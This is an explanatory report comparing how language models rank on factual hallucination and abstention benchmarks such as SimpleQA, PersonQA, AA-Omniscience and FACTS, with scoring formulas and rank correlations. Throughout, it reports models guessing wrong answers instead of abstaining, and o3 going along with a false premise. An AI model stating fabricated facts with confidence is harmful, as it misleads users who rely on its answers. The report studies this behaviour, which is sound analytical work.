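# Do Hallucination and Abstention Rankings of Language Models Hold Across Factual Benchmarks?

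## What do factual benchmarks measure, and what would it mean for two of them to agree?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent text whether or not they have the facts. Researchers call a false statement in that text a hallucination. When a model declines to answer, for example by saying that it does not know, they call it abstention. Factual benchmarks measure how often models do each, using a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to many models under the same conditions, count the outcomes and publish a ranking.

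People usually use a factual benchmark's scores to judge whether a model makes things up. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot to answer the benchmark questions themselves, such as who won the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award. The scores support that broader judgment only if a different set of questions would put the same models in roughly the same order. To test this, researchers have to decide beforehand what the scores count and what would qualify as agreement.

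### One question, three outcomes

The basic test is closed-book, meaning the model answers without a search engine or documents to consult. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with tools score almost perfectly on its questions, while the best model without tools gets 55.3% right.

Every item pairs a question with a reference answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates the grading with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The model under test replies in free text, and a second language model, the grader, compares the reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, even if the reply adds the minutes of his goals. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A reply that names both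 men and admits to being unsure is also incorrect, because it still contradicts the reference answer. "I don't know" and advice to look the match up online both count as not attempted.

Marking is this simple only because of how the questions were written. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required each question to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, so a writer had to ask "which city" rather than "where". A second person then answered each question independently, and the team dropped the question if the two answers differed. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are still faulty. The benchmark tests only short answers, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

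### Five benchmarks

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 questions on subjects from science to television. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from the company's models was wrong, so the set is hard by design. SimpleQA Verified is a 1,000-question revision by Google researchers, who removed near-duplicates and corrected faulty answers.

PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house set of questions about people. OpenAI reports its results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, such as the one for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Outsiders know little else about it. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogged about that card a few days later, found no further details.

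*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the prompt tells each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, for instance because the premise is false or a necessary detail is missing. Abstention is the right response to these questions, whereas on SimpleQA, where every question has an answer, it reflects a limit of the model. The main score is therefore abstention recall, which measures how often a model abstains when it should.

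### Three counts, seven scores

A SimpleQA-style test records only three counts for each model, which are its correct answers (c), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (a). They add up to the total number of questions (N), so c + i + a = N. The table below defines the scores that researchers publish in terms of these counts, and gives their values for two models from the run by Haas and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

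| Score | Formula | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | (c + i) / N | 98.9% | 35.5% |
| Accuracy | c / N | 55.3% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy when attempted | c / (c + i) | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| Error rate | i / N | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Guessing rate | i / (N − c) | 97.5% | 20.2% |
| F1 | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | 55.6% | 28.3% |
| Omniscience Index | 100(c − i) / N | 11.7 | 2.9 |

The error rate, the guessing rate and the index can be calculated from the published figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts 98.9% of all questions and answers 55.3% of all questions correctly, so its error rate is 43.6%. The remaining 44.7% are questions it either gets wrong or doesn't attempt. It gets almost all of these wrong instead of abstaining, which gives a guessing rate of 43.6 / 44.7 = 97.5%. Claude Opus 4 attempts 35.5% and answers 19.2% correctly, so its error rate is 16.3% and its guessing rate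 is 16.3 / 80.8 = 20.2%.

F1, the headline score of both SimpleQA and its revision, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempted, an average that is closer to the smaller of the two. The Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from right ones. AA-Omniscience has a fourth label, partial, for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. Partial answers count in N and in the denominator of the guessing rate, but they neither add to the index nor subtract from it.

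Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4 hallucinates more depends on the denominator. As a share of all questions, Gemini's rate is 43.6% and Claude's is 16.3%. As a share of the questions each model failed to get right, the rates are 97.5% and 20.2%. As a share of the answers each model gave, they are 44.1% and 45.9%, which makes Claude slightly worse. All three can reasonably be called a hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues use the name for the guessing rate. OpenAI, in the o3 and o4-mini card, describes its "hallucination rate" only as a check on how often the model hallucinated, and gives no denominator. Two documents may therefore report 44% and 98% for the same model, based on the same responses to the same questions.

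### When a guess pays

The scores also differ in how likely a model must be to answer correctly before guessing improves its result. Suppose a model has probability q of getting a question right and can either answer or abstain.

Under plain accuracy, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Under the Omniscience Index, a guess with probability q of being right gains q points on average and loses 1 − q, so guessing raises the expected score only when q is above 50%. Wei and colleagues proposed a more general score that subtracts k points for each wrong answer, and the index is the case where k = 1. The break-even probability is k / (k + 1), so with a penalty of 9 points a model should be 90% confident before guessing improves its expected score.

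F1 discourages guessing more than accuracy does, but it still rewards some guesses that are likely to be wrong. Wei and colleagues, who credit the point to Adam Kalai, note that a model that is more than half sure of an answer always raises its expected F1 by guessing. The threshold is usually lower than that. An extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator 2c + 2i + a and, on average, 2q to the numerator, where q is the probability that the answer is correct, so the score rises whenever q exceeds half the model's current F1. That threshold is 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for Claude Opus 4. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that still scores SimpleQA Verified by F1, calls abstention under this metric "neither free nor fatal". That is fair, but for a weak model the penalty for guessing nearly disappears. On the original SimpleQA, Claude 3 Haiku had an F1 of 8.2% and GPT-4o mini 8.6%, although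 Claude 3 Haiku was wrong on 19.6% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on 90.5%.

The guessing rate has the opposite fault. Guessing never improves a model's score, and knowing more can worsen it. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions. One gets 30 right and abstains on 50, for a guessing rate of 20/70, or 29%. The other gets 60 right and abstains on 20, for a guessing rate of 20/40, or 50%. The second model has the worse score even though it answers twice as many questions correctly and makes the same number of mistakes.

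A model can also rank high on the Omniscience Index by abstaining. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in their launch table. None of the actual models came close to declining every question, and the lowest attempt rate was 42%.

The problem in each case is that three counts with a fixed sum carry two independent pieces of information: roughly, how much the model knows and what it does when it does not know. A single number has to combine them using some weighting. Accuracy and the guessing rate together preserve all the information, because readers can calculate the three shares from them, so a table that reports both is more useful than one that reports any combined score.

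### The metric reorders the models

Metrics that weigh wrong answers and abstentions differently can rank models differently on identical responses. Among the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested on SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 is seventh by F1 but ninth by accuracy, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Google's leaderboard for the benchmark uses F1, while Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, which records an independent run, reports accuracy because it is easier to interpret.

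The earlier SimpleQA results contain a similar case. GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy, 38.2% to 28.9%, and on F1, 38.4% to 35.0%. But GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.1%. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, as the Omniscience Index does, gives GPT-4o −22.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2, which reverses their order.

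On AA-Omniscience, the top-ranked model also depends on the metric. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, while Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index with an accuracy of 36%. In Artificial Analysis's results from April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. Artificial Analysis now labels the benchmark v1.1 and charts a "Net Score" where older pages have the Omniscience Index. According to Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model results, the firm's overall model ranking gives Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If the non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the guessing rate, applying the same two-to-one weighting to the SimpleQA Verified figures puts Claude Opus 4 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39.4 to 37.7. The index, calculated from the same counts, puts Gemini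 2.5 Pro ahead.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the model is used for. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 overtakes it at a penalty of about 1.3, but both totals are below zero at that point, so a user for whom wrong answers are that harmful would do better using neither model.

### Same level, same order

Suppose now that two benchmarks report the same metric, with the same denominator. There are still several things that "they agree" could mean.

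Two benchmarks could agree in level, meaning that a model gets about the same percentage right on both. A hospital would need this kind of agreement to predict how often a chatbot will be wrong on the wards. It is also the least likely kind, because the people who build a benchmark largely choose the level. They can remove easy questions until the best models fail half of those left. GPT-5 gets 50.9% right on SimpleQA Verified and, in its high-effort setting, 39% on AA-Omniscience, but this difference doesn't imply a change in what the model knows.

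A weaker form of agreement is agreement in order, where two benchmarks rank the models the same way even if their percentages differ. This is enough for a buyer who only has to choose between the models. Statisticians measure it with a rank correlation, which has two common versions. Both range from 1, when the two lists have the same order, to −1, when one list is the reverse of the other, and are around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

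For n models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two lists and the sum runs over all models. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of models that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs.

The arithmetic is the same for comparing two tests as for comparing two scores from one test, so this example uses four models from SimpleQA Verified. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the best score, which for the guessing rate is the lowest.

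| Model | Accuracy | Omniscience Index formula | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% (1) | 11.7 (1) | 97.5% (4) |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% (2) | 7.2 (2) | 89.0% (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% (3) | −41.3 (4) | 95.7% (3) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% (4) | 2.9 (3) | 20.2% (1) |

Two models each move one place between the accuracy ranking and the index ranking, so the squared differences sum to 2 and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs of models keep their order and one flips, so Kendall's coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 trade first and last place between the accuracy ranking and the guessing-rate ranking, so the squared differences sum to 18 and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. One pair keeps its order and five flip, so Kendall's coefficient is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

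Both comparisons use one set of responses from one run. Someone who compared accuracy on one benchmark with "hallucination rate" on another could easily find a correlation of −0.8 and conclude that the benchmarks disagree, even if the models had behaved identically on both.

Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are 0.1 points apart on F1, but swapping them would lower the coefficient as much as swapping two neighbours 20 points apart. Rank correlations can also easily be high by chance when the list is short. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders give a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 or more against any fixed ranking, so a random order would score that high one time in six.

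### Same response to difficulty

Two tests can rank models identically but still disagree on how a model responds as more questions exceed its knowledge, which matters for hallucination. On a harder test, every model gives fewer correct answers and can replace them with either abstentions or errors.

Three hypothetical models each get 70 of 100 questions right on an easy test and 30 of 100 on a hard one. They differ in their guessing rate, the share of the remaining questions that they answer wrongly instead of declining to answer. The first model gives 6 wrong answers on the easy test and 14 on the hard one, a guessing rate of 20% on both. The second gives 27 and 63, a rate of 90% on both. For these two models, the guessing rate on the easy test and the accuracy on the hard test are enough to predict the number of errors on the hard test. The third model gives 9 wrong answers on the easy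 test and 42 on the hard one. Its guessing rate rises from 30%, close to the first model's, to 60%, so the same prediction would be too low.

The order by error rate is the same on both tests, with the third model in the middle each time, and both rank correlations are 1. The correlations do not show that one of the three models has changed its behaviour. Jackson and colleagues, who sort models into four types by accuracy and reliability, warn that the types are relative to the models they tested and that readers should not assume they carry over to question sets of a different difficulty.

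## Do general-knowledge questions and questions about people rank models alike?

Several times in 2025, OpenAI published its models' scores on both SimpleQA and PersonQA, its set of questions about people. The models had no web access in either test, according to OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). The models that make the fewest errors on one test usually make the fewest on the other. But the error rates themselves differ greatly between the tests, and so can the ranking of models by how often they abstain.

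### What the "hallucination rate" counts

OpenAI publishes each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate", but not its abstention rate. If both figures are shares of all questions, the abstention rate is 100% minus their sum. The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini casts some doubt on this, because OpenAI says there that both tests measure accuracy on attempted answers. But if both figures were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, and for the older model o1 they add up to 91% on SimpleQA and 63% on PersonQA.

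On SimpleQA, OpenAI's hallucination rate is the error rate, meaning the share of all questions that a model answers wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong and abstains on 52%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the same 26% as the model's hallucination rate.

OpenAI defines the two metrics once for both tests, so the PersonQA rates are very probably shares of all questions too. If they were shares of attempted answers instead, the three abstention figures in the next table would rise by 4 to 15 points, but the models would stay in the same order.

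### o1, o3 and o4-mini

The three models on the April card are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In the table, the shares of right and wrong answers come from the card. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting those shares from 100%, so they could be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA abstained | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong | PersonQA abstained |
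|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 36% | 48% | 16% |

On both tests, o1 makes the fewest errors, followed by o3 and then o4-mini, while o3 is the most accurate, followed by o1 and then o4-mini. o1 also abstains most on both tests and o3 least, although o3 and o4-mini are so close on SimpleQA that rounding could account for their order. This agreement is weak evidence on its own, since three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

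The gaps between the models differ between the two benchmarks. o3's error rate is 7 points above o1's on SimpleQA and 17 points above it on PersonQA, where it is twice as high. The gap between o3 and o4-mini is smaller on PersonQA, at 15 points compared with 28 on SimpleQA. The doubling on PersonQA made the news in April 2025, but Willison (2025), in *21st April 2025*, wasn't sure that it deserved dozens of headlines. The table he copied from the card had only the PersonQA rows. The SimpleQA rows, which now appear beside them, show a smaller rise, from 44% to 51%.

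o1 is the most informative of the three because it gets 47% right on both tests. Each test therefore contains the same share of questions that it can't answer correctly, 53%. On SimpleQA it answers most of those anyway, for a guessing rate of 83%, and on PersonQA it declines most of them, for a guessing rate of 30%. So how much a model doesn't know is not enough to predict how often it will make something up. Perhaps an unfamiliar name is a clearer cue to abstain than an obscure detail about a familiar subject, but outsiders can't check this without the PersonQA questions.

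The guessing rate also falls for the other two models, from 100% to 80% for o3 and from 99% to 75% for o4-mini. Applying each model's SimpleQA guessing rate to the share of PersonQA questions it did not answer correctly gives predicted PersonQA error rates of 44% for o1, 41% for o3 and 63% for o4-mini. The actual rates were 16%, 33% and 48%.

OpenAI attributes the difference between o1 and o3 to o3 making more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. The PersonQA results support this, since o3 attempts 29 more of every 100 questions than o1 and gets 12 more right and 17 more wrong. On SimpleQA, o1 already attempts 91 of every 100 questions, which leaves o3 little room to attempt more. We can't learn much about how readily models abstain from a test on which nearly all of them answer nearly every question.

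If each wrong answer cancels a right one, as in the Omniscience Index, o1 leads o3 by five points on both tests.

### Five more models

OpenAI also released paired scores for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and later that year for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights it published. The GPT-4.5 figures for SimpleQA come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, and those for PersonQA come from *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. OpenAI reports both tests for the gpt-oss models in one model card. Abstention is again the share of questions left after counting correct and incorrect answers.

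| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA abstained | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong | PersonQA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With GPT-4.5* | | | | | | |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| *With gpt-oss* | | | | | | |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |
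| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |

The news article *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) cites the same GPT-4.5 card but gives GPT-4o a PersonQA hallucination rate of 30%, not 52%. GPT-4o ranks behind GPT-4.5 and o1 at either rate.

Within each group of three models, the accuracy ranking is the same on both tests, and so is the error ranking, but the abstention ranking differs. gpt-oss-120b abstains more than the other two models in its group on SimpleQA and less than either on PersonQA. The SimpleQA margin is only about 3 points, but that is more than 130 questions. Its guessing rate also changes from the lowest of the three on SimpleQA, at 94%, to the highest on PersonQA, at 70%. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o have nearly the same abstention rate on SimpleQA, about zero,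 but differ by 17 points on PersonQA if the disputed figure is right.

The ranking by error rate is probably more stable because it mostly reflects accuracy. When models attempt nearly every question, as they do on SimpleQA, the error rate is roughly 100% minus the accuracy, and models that are more accurate on general subjects also tend to be more accurate on questions about people. The ranking probably won't hold for a model that has low accuracy and often abstains.

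o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, seems to be such a case. It got 15% of SimpleQA right and 80.3% wrong, far worse than o1. On PersonQA, press reports in April 2025 put its hallucination rate at 14.8%, slightly better than o1's 16%. When o4-mini and the gpt-oss models did badly, OpenAI called this expected, because smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. o3-mini's PersonQA score doesn't fit that rule.

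Across the eight models, using the latest pair of scores for each, the Spearman correlation between error rates on the two tests is 0.40. Without o3-mini, which abstains heavily, it is 0.86. Both figures are rough because they mix results from different cards, but they show how much one such model can affect the correlation in a list this short.

### OpenAI tests Claude

All eight of those models come from OpenAI. The best source for comparing developers is a summer 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with reasoning on, and compared their results with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

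One of the tests was the Person Hallucinations Test, then in its fourth version. It takes facts about real people, such as birth dates, citizenship, spouses and doctoral advisors, from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Templates turn these into prompts for either a single detail, such as the date to put in a person's infobox (the summary panel of a Wikipedia article), or a whole biography. Models may decline to answer, but one wrong detail in an answer makes the entire response count as a hallucination.

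That rule penalizes long answers. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each detail right, independently of the others, a one-detail reply contains an error 5% of the time and a ten-detail reply about 40% of the time.

The Claude models hardly ever hallucinated on this test, mainly because they often refused to answer. The questions they did answer were often about well-known figures such as King Constantine II of Greece. They refused almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but also many more false ones. When asked for a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about her, while o3 wrote a full account that OpenAI counts as correct.

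The two developers' models differed in the same way on the other test, SimpleQA without browsing. The Claude models often declined to answer, at rates that varied widely by subject, while OpenAI's models answered almost everything and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI reports refusal rates of up to 70% for Claude across its hallucination tests.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI found about the same ratio of right to wrong answers for o3 and both Claude models. Claude's refusals reduced the number of errors a user would see, but the answers it did give were about as likely to be wrong as o3's. That is unexpected, because a model that declines most questions ought to answer the ones it is surest of, and so do better on them than a model that answers everything.

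### GPT-4o and o3 change places

OpenAI describes the SimpleQA results as mirroring and amplifying those of the person test, which is fair as a comparison of the two companies but not of OpenAI's own models. On the person test, GPT-4o did best of all, and GPT-4.1 also beat o3 and o4-mini. On SimpleQA, o3 beats GPT-4o. The GPT-5 card reports 54% right and 46% wrong for o3, and 44% right and 52% wrong for GPT-4o. o3 also beats GPT-4.1 on accuracy, by 49.4% to 41.6%, in *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, which collects scores from several places.

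The GPT-5 card allows a similar comparison for seven models. Besides SimpleQA, OpenAI used FActScore, a benchmark that asks for biographies of notable people. In the run shown here, the models writing the biographies had no web access. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each biography, and another checked them on the web in batches of ten. The score is the share of claims that are false, so a refusal doesn't count against a model. The biography figures come from OpenAI's bar chart, with bars matched to models by the order of the legend.

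| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA abstained | False claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 5.6% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 7.8% |

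GPT-4o and o3 also change places here, with o3's share of false claims more than four times GPT-4o's. The Spearman correlation between SimpleQA error rates and the share of claims that are false is 0.54. It falls to 0.46 if SimpleQA errors are counted as a share of attempted answers, which is closer to how FActScore counts. o4-mini has the highest error rate on both tests, but several of the models ranked above it move two or three places.

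On PersonQA, o3 makes either far fewer errors than GPT-4o or about as many, so the benchmark doesn't support the conclusion that reasoning models such as o3 are bad at questions about people. o3's error rate is 33%, and GPT-4o's is either 52% or 30%, depending on which report of the GPT-4.5 card is correct. SimpleQA also includes questions about people. In the revision by Haas and colleagues, the answer to 20% of the questions is a person, and other questions ask about someone's birthday or wedding.

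The form of the answer may matter more than the subject. The two tests that GPT-4o wins both ask for biographies, where a model chooses how many details to include and so how many it could get wrong. The Person Hallucinations Test also contains prompts with a false premise. One asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet who died in 1990. o3 accepted that there were allegations and replied that they had no effect because he was already dead. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise.

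SimpleQA is also biased against GPT-4o, because OpenAI used that model and GPT-3.5 to pick out hard questions. The test therefore includes questions that GPT-4o had already answered incorrectly, but its questions were not selected this way against o3 or the Claude models. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this lowers GPT-4o's score, so it is unclear how much of the reversal would remain on a neutral set of questions.

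### Does training with a browser explain it?

OpenAI suggests that its models answer so readily without a browser because it optimised them on the assumption that they could browse the web. This would fit the rise in PersonQA errors from o1 to o3, since OpenAI launched o3 with the ability to search the web and use other tools while reasoning.

The biography scores offer some support for this suggestion. With browsing, the share of false claims falls from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 and from 37.7% to 5.1% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's chart. But looking things up would help any model, however it was trained. gpt-5-thinking also learned to browse, and only 3.7% of its claims are false without a browser. OpenAI says that it trained the GPT-5 models both to search well and to hallucinate less when relying on memory, so learning to search does not have to make a model hallucinate more offline. The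 suggestion also has to explain why GPT-4o, which answers nearly every SimpleQA question, still did best on the person test. A proper check would compare two versions of one model that differ only in whether they had a browser during training.

If OpenAI is right, closed-book rankings are less relevant to ChatGPT, where browsing is on by default, than to the many applications that call the models without browsing.

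### Scores that move between cards

The same model can get quite different scores from one OpenAI document to the next. o4-mini's PersonQA error rate was 48% in April 2025 and 36.1% in the gpt-oss card. Its accuracy stayed at 36%, so the drop in errors came entirely from abstention, which rose from 16% to 28%. o1 got 55% of PersonQA questions right and 20% wrong in February, compared with 47% and 16% in April. On SimpleQA, o3's error rate was 51% in April and 46% in the GPT-5 card.

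OpenAI warns that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of live models, and that these may "vary slightly" from the values at launch. But the 12-point change in o4-mini's PersonQA figure is not slight. In April, o3 and o4-mini were 15 points apart on PersonQA, and with the newer figure for o4-mini the gap would be 3 points. Likewise, o3's newer SimpleQA score would put it 2 points behind o1 instead of 7. The order of the models would stay the same in both cases.

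An update to the model, a new prompt, a new grader or a change to the questions could cause such a shift. Outsiders can rerun SimpleQA's public questions to narrow down the cause, but they can't do this with PersonQA because it is private. It is also unclear how PersonQA relates to the Person Hallucinations Test.

Paired scores are scarcer for later models. The hallucination section of the GPT-5 card reports SimpleQA but not PersonQA. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also reports only SimpleQA of the two, with error rates of 49% and 52% for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. Evidence on how newer models answer questions about people is mostly informal. Monperrus, a professor who has asked a long list of models about himself, got two false statements from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and none from the much smaller gpt-5-nano or from Claude Opus 4.5. qwen3-235b gave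 no biography and replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which he accepts as correct.

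## How closely do rankings agree when many models take several tests?

OpenAI's paired scores cover at most eight models, so few that one unusual model can halve a correlation. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 models on newly written questions and compared the resulting ranking with an existing leaderboard.

### New questions against an old leaderboard

The leaderboard is aiXamine, which the same group built. Its hallucination score draws on fixed question sets, including SimpleQA, the older trivia collection TriviaQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For the new test, a language model chose topics, looked up Wikipedia passages and wrote questions that those passages answer. Three small models tried each question, and the generator used their results to aim for a useful level of difficulty. A second group of models helped select the questions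 that best separate strong models from weak ones. The 24 ranked models took no part in the selection. Each ranked model's score is its non-hallucination rate, which counts both correct answers and abstentions as successes, so it equals 100% minus the error rate.

Deniz and colleagues report a Kendall coefficient of 0.567 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.709 between the two rankings, with 77.9% of 190 pairs of models in the same order. But 190 pairs means 20 models, not the full 24. The published ranks give exactly the same coefficients when four models from Google's Gemma 3 family are left out. In that case, 145 pairs keep their order, 39 flip and 6 tie on the new test, and counting each tie as half a match gives 77.9%. Without ties, that percentage would mean a Kendall coefficient of 0.56, which the standard adjustment for ties raises to 0.567.

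Including the four Gemma 3 models again raises Kendall's coefficient to 0.68. These models rank at or near the bottom of both lists, so almost every pair that includes one of them keeps its order. Adding weak models to a panel will nearly always increase agreement, even if the order among the strong models is no more stable.

Agreement also depends on which older test the new ranking is compared with. The new ranking has a Kendall coefficient of 0.695 with SimpleQA and 0.653 with TriviaQA, but only 0.289 with TruthfulQA, which could be chance. TruthfulQA measures something different, since a model can know many facts and still repeat a popular myth. It may also be a poor test by now. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers in it and argue that models have seen its questions in training.

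Even 0.695 probably understates the match with SimpleQA, because the new test doesn't agree perfectly with itself. Deniz and colleagues ran their whole pipeline three times, and the rankings from those runs had an average Kendall coefficient of about 0.74. SimpleQA therefore predicts the new ranking almost as well as another run of the same pipeline does. (In a separate check on two pools of about 4,700 questions each, the rankings agreed at 0.97, so the lower figure may come from using fewer questions per run.)

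In the largest moves, Gemma 4 31B falls from 5th to 14th, Gemma 4 26B falls from 9th to 18th, and Grok 4 Fast climbs from 17th to 9th. But the models from 4th to 14th place on the new test all score between 89.1% and 91.0%, so a difference of about two points accounts for Gemma 4 31B's nine-place drop. The same four models lead both lists. The top three are the smaller models GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the tables misleadingly label GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude-4.5, and GPT-4o is fourth.

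### A test on which almost nobody abstains

The 24 models abstained on 2.28% of the new questions on average, and the most cautious, Qwen3.5-4B, abstained on 10.07%. At rates this low, the error rate is close to 100% minus the accuracy. Deniz and colleagues checked this by ranking the models on accuracy when attempted instead, and the two rankings agreed at 0.934. This means that abstention isn't driving their results, but also that the comparison mainly tests whether accuracy rankings carry over and provides very little evidence about abstention rankings.

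GPT-5 mini's results show how much a test like this can miss. The model abstained on 2.7% of the new questions, but on 59.6% of SimpleQA Verified in the run by Haas and colleagues. Most of that difference is due to difficulty, since it got about 90% of the new questions right and only 17.3% of SimpleQA Verified. The guessing rate should remove that effect because it ignores the questions a model gets right, but it still differs widely, at 72% on the new test and 28% on SimpleQA Verified.

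Claude Haiku 4.5 does much the same. Its guessing rate is 56% on the new test but was at most 18% on SimpleQA Verified, since it declined 82% of the questions there when Epoch AI asked them without further instructions.

Perhaps when a model misses a question on an easy test, it has learned part of the answer, while on a hard test it more often has learned nothing relevant. The errors on the new test fit this explanation, since even someone who knows a subject well can easily give a slightly wrong figure without noticing. Models got 31.7% of the numerical and statistical answers wrong on average, but fewer than 9% of the years and decades. Whatever the cause, the guessing rate from an easy test would have badly overstated how often these two models guess on a hard one.

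### SimpleQA Verified and FACTS

A better comparison needs harder questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 15 models on four tests from Google. One, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 closed-book questions about things many users have looked up, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The team favoured less popular topics and kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using a search tool, and three people checked each one and found a Wikipedia page to support it.

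Eight of the 15 models are also in the SimpleQA Verified run. In the table, "SQV" stands for SimpleQA Verified and "FACTS" for the closed-book part of the suite. The guessing rates follow from the other figures.

| Model | Right, SQV | Right, FACTS | Abstained, SQV | Abstained, FACTS | Guessing rate, SQV | Guessing rate, FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 63.2% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 97.5% | 94.8% |
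| o3 | 51.6% | 57.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 98.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 55.7% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 51.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 98.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 30.6% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 95.7% | 92.7% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 20.4% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 95.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 16.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 27.9% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 20.3% | 66.1% | 45.1% | 24.5% | 43.4% |

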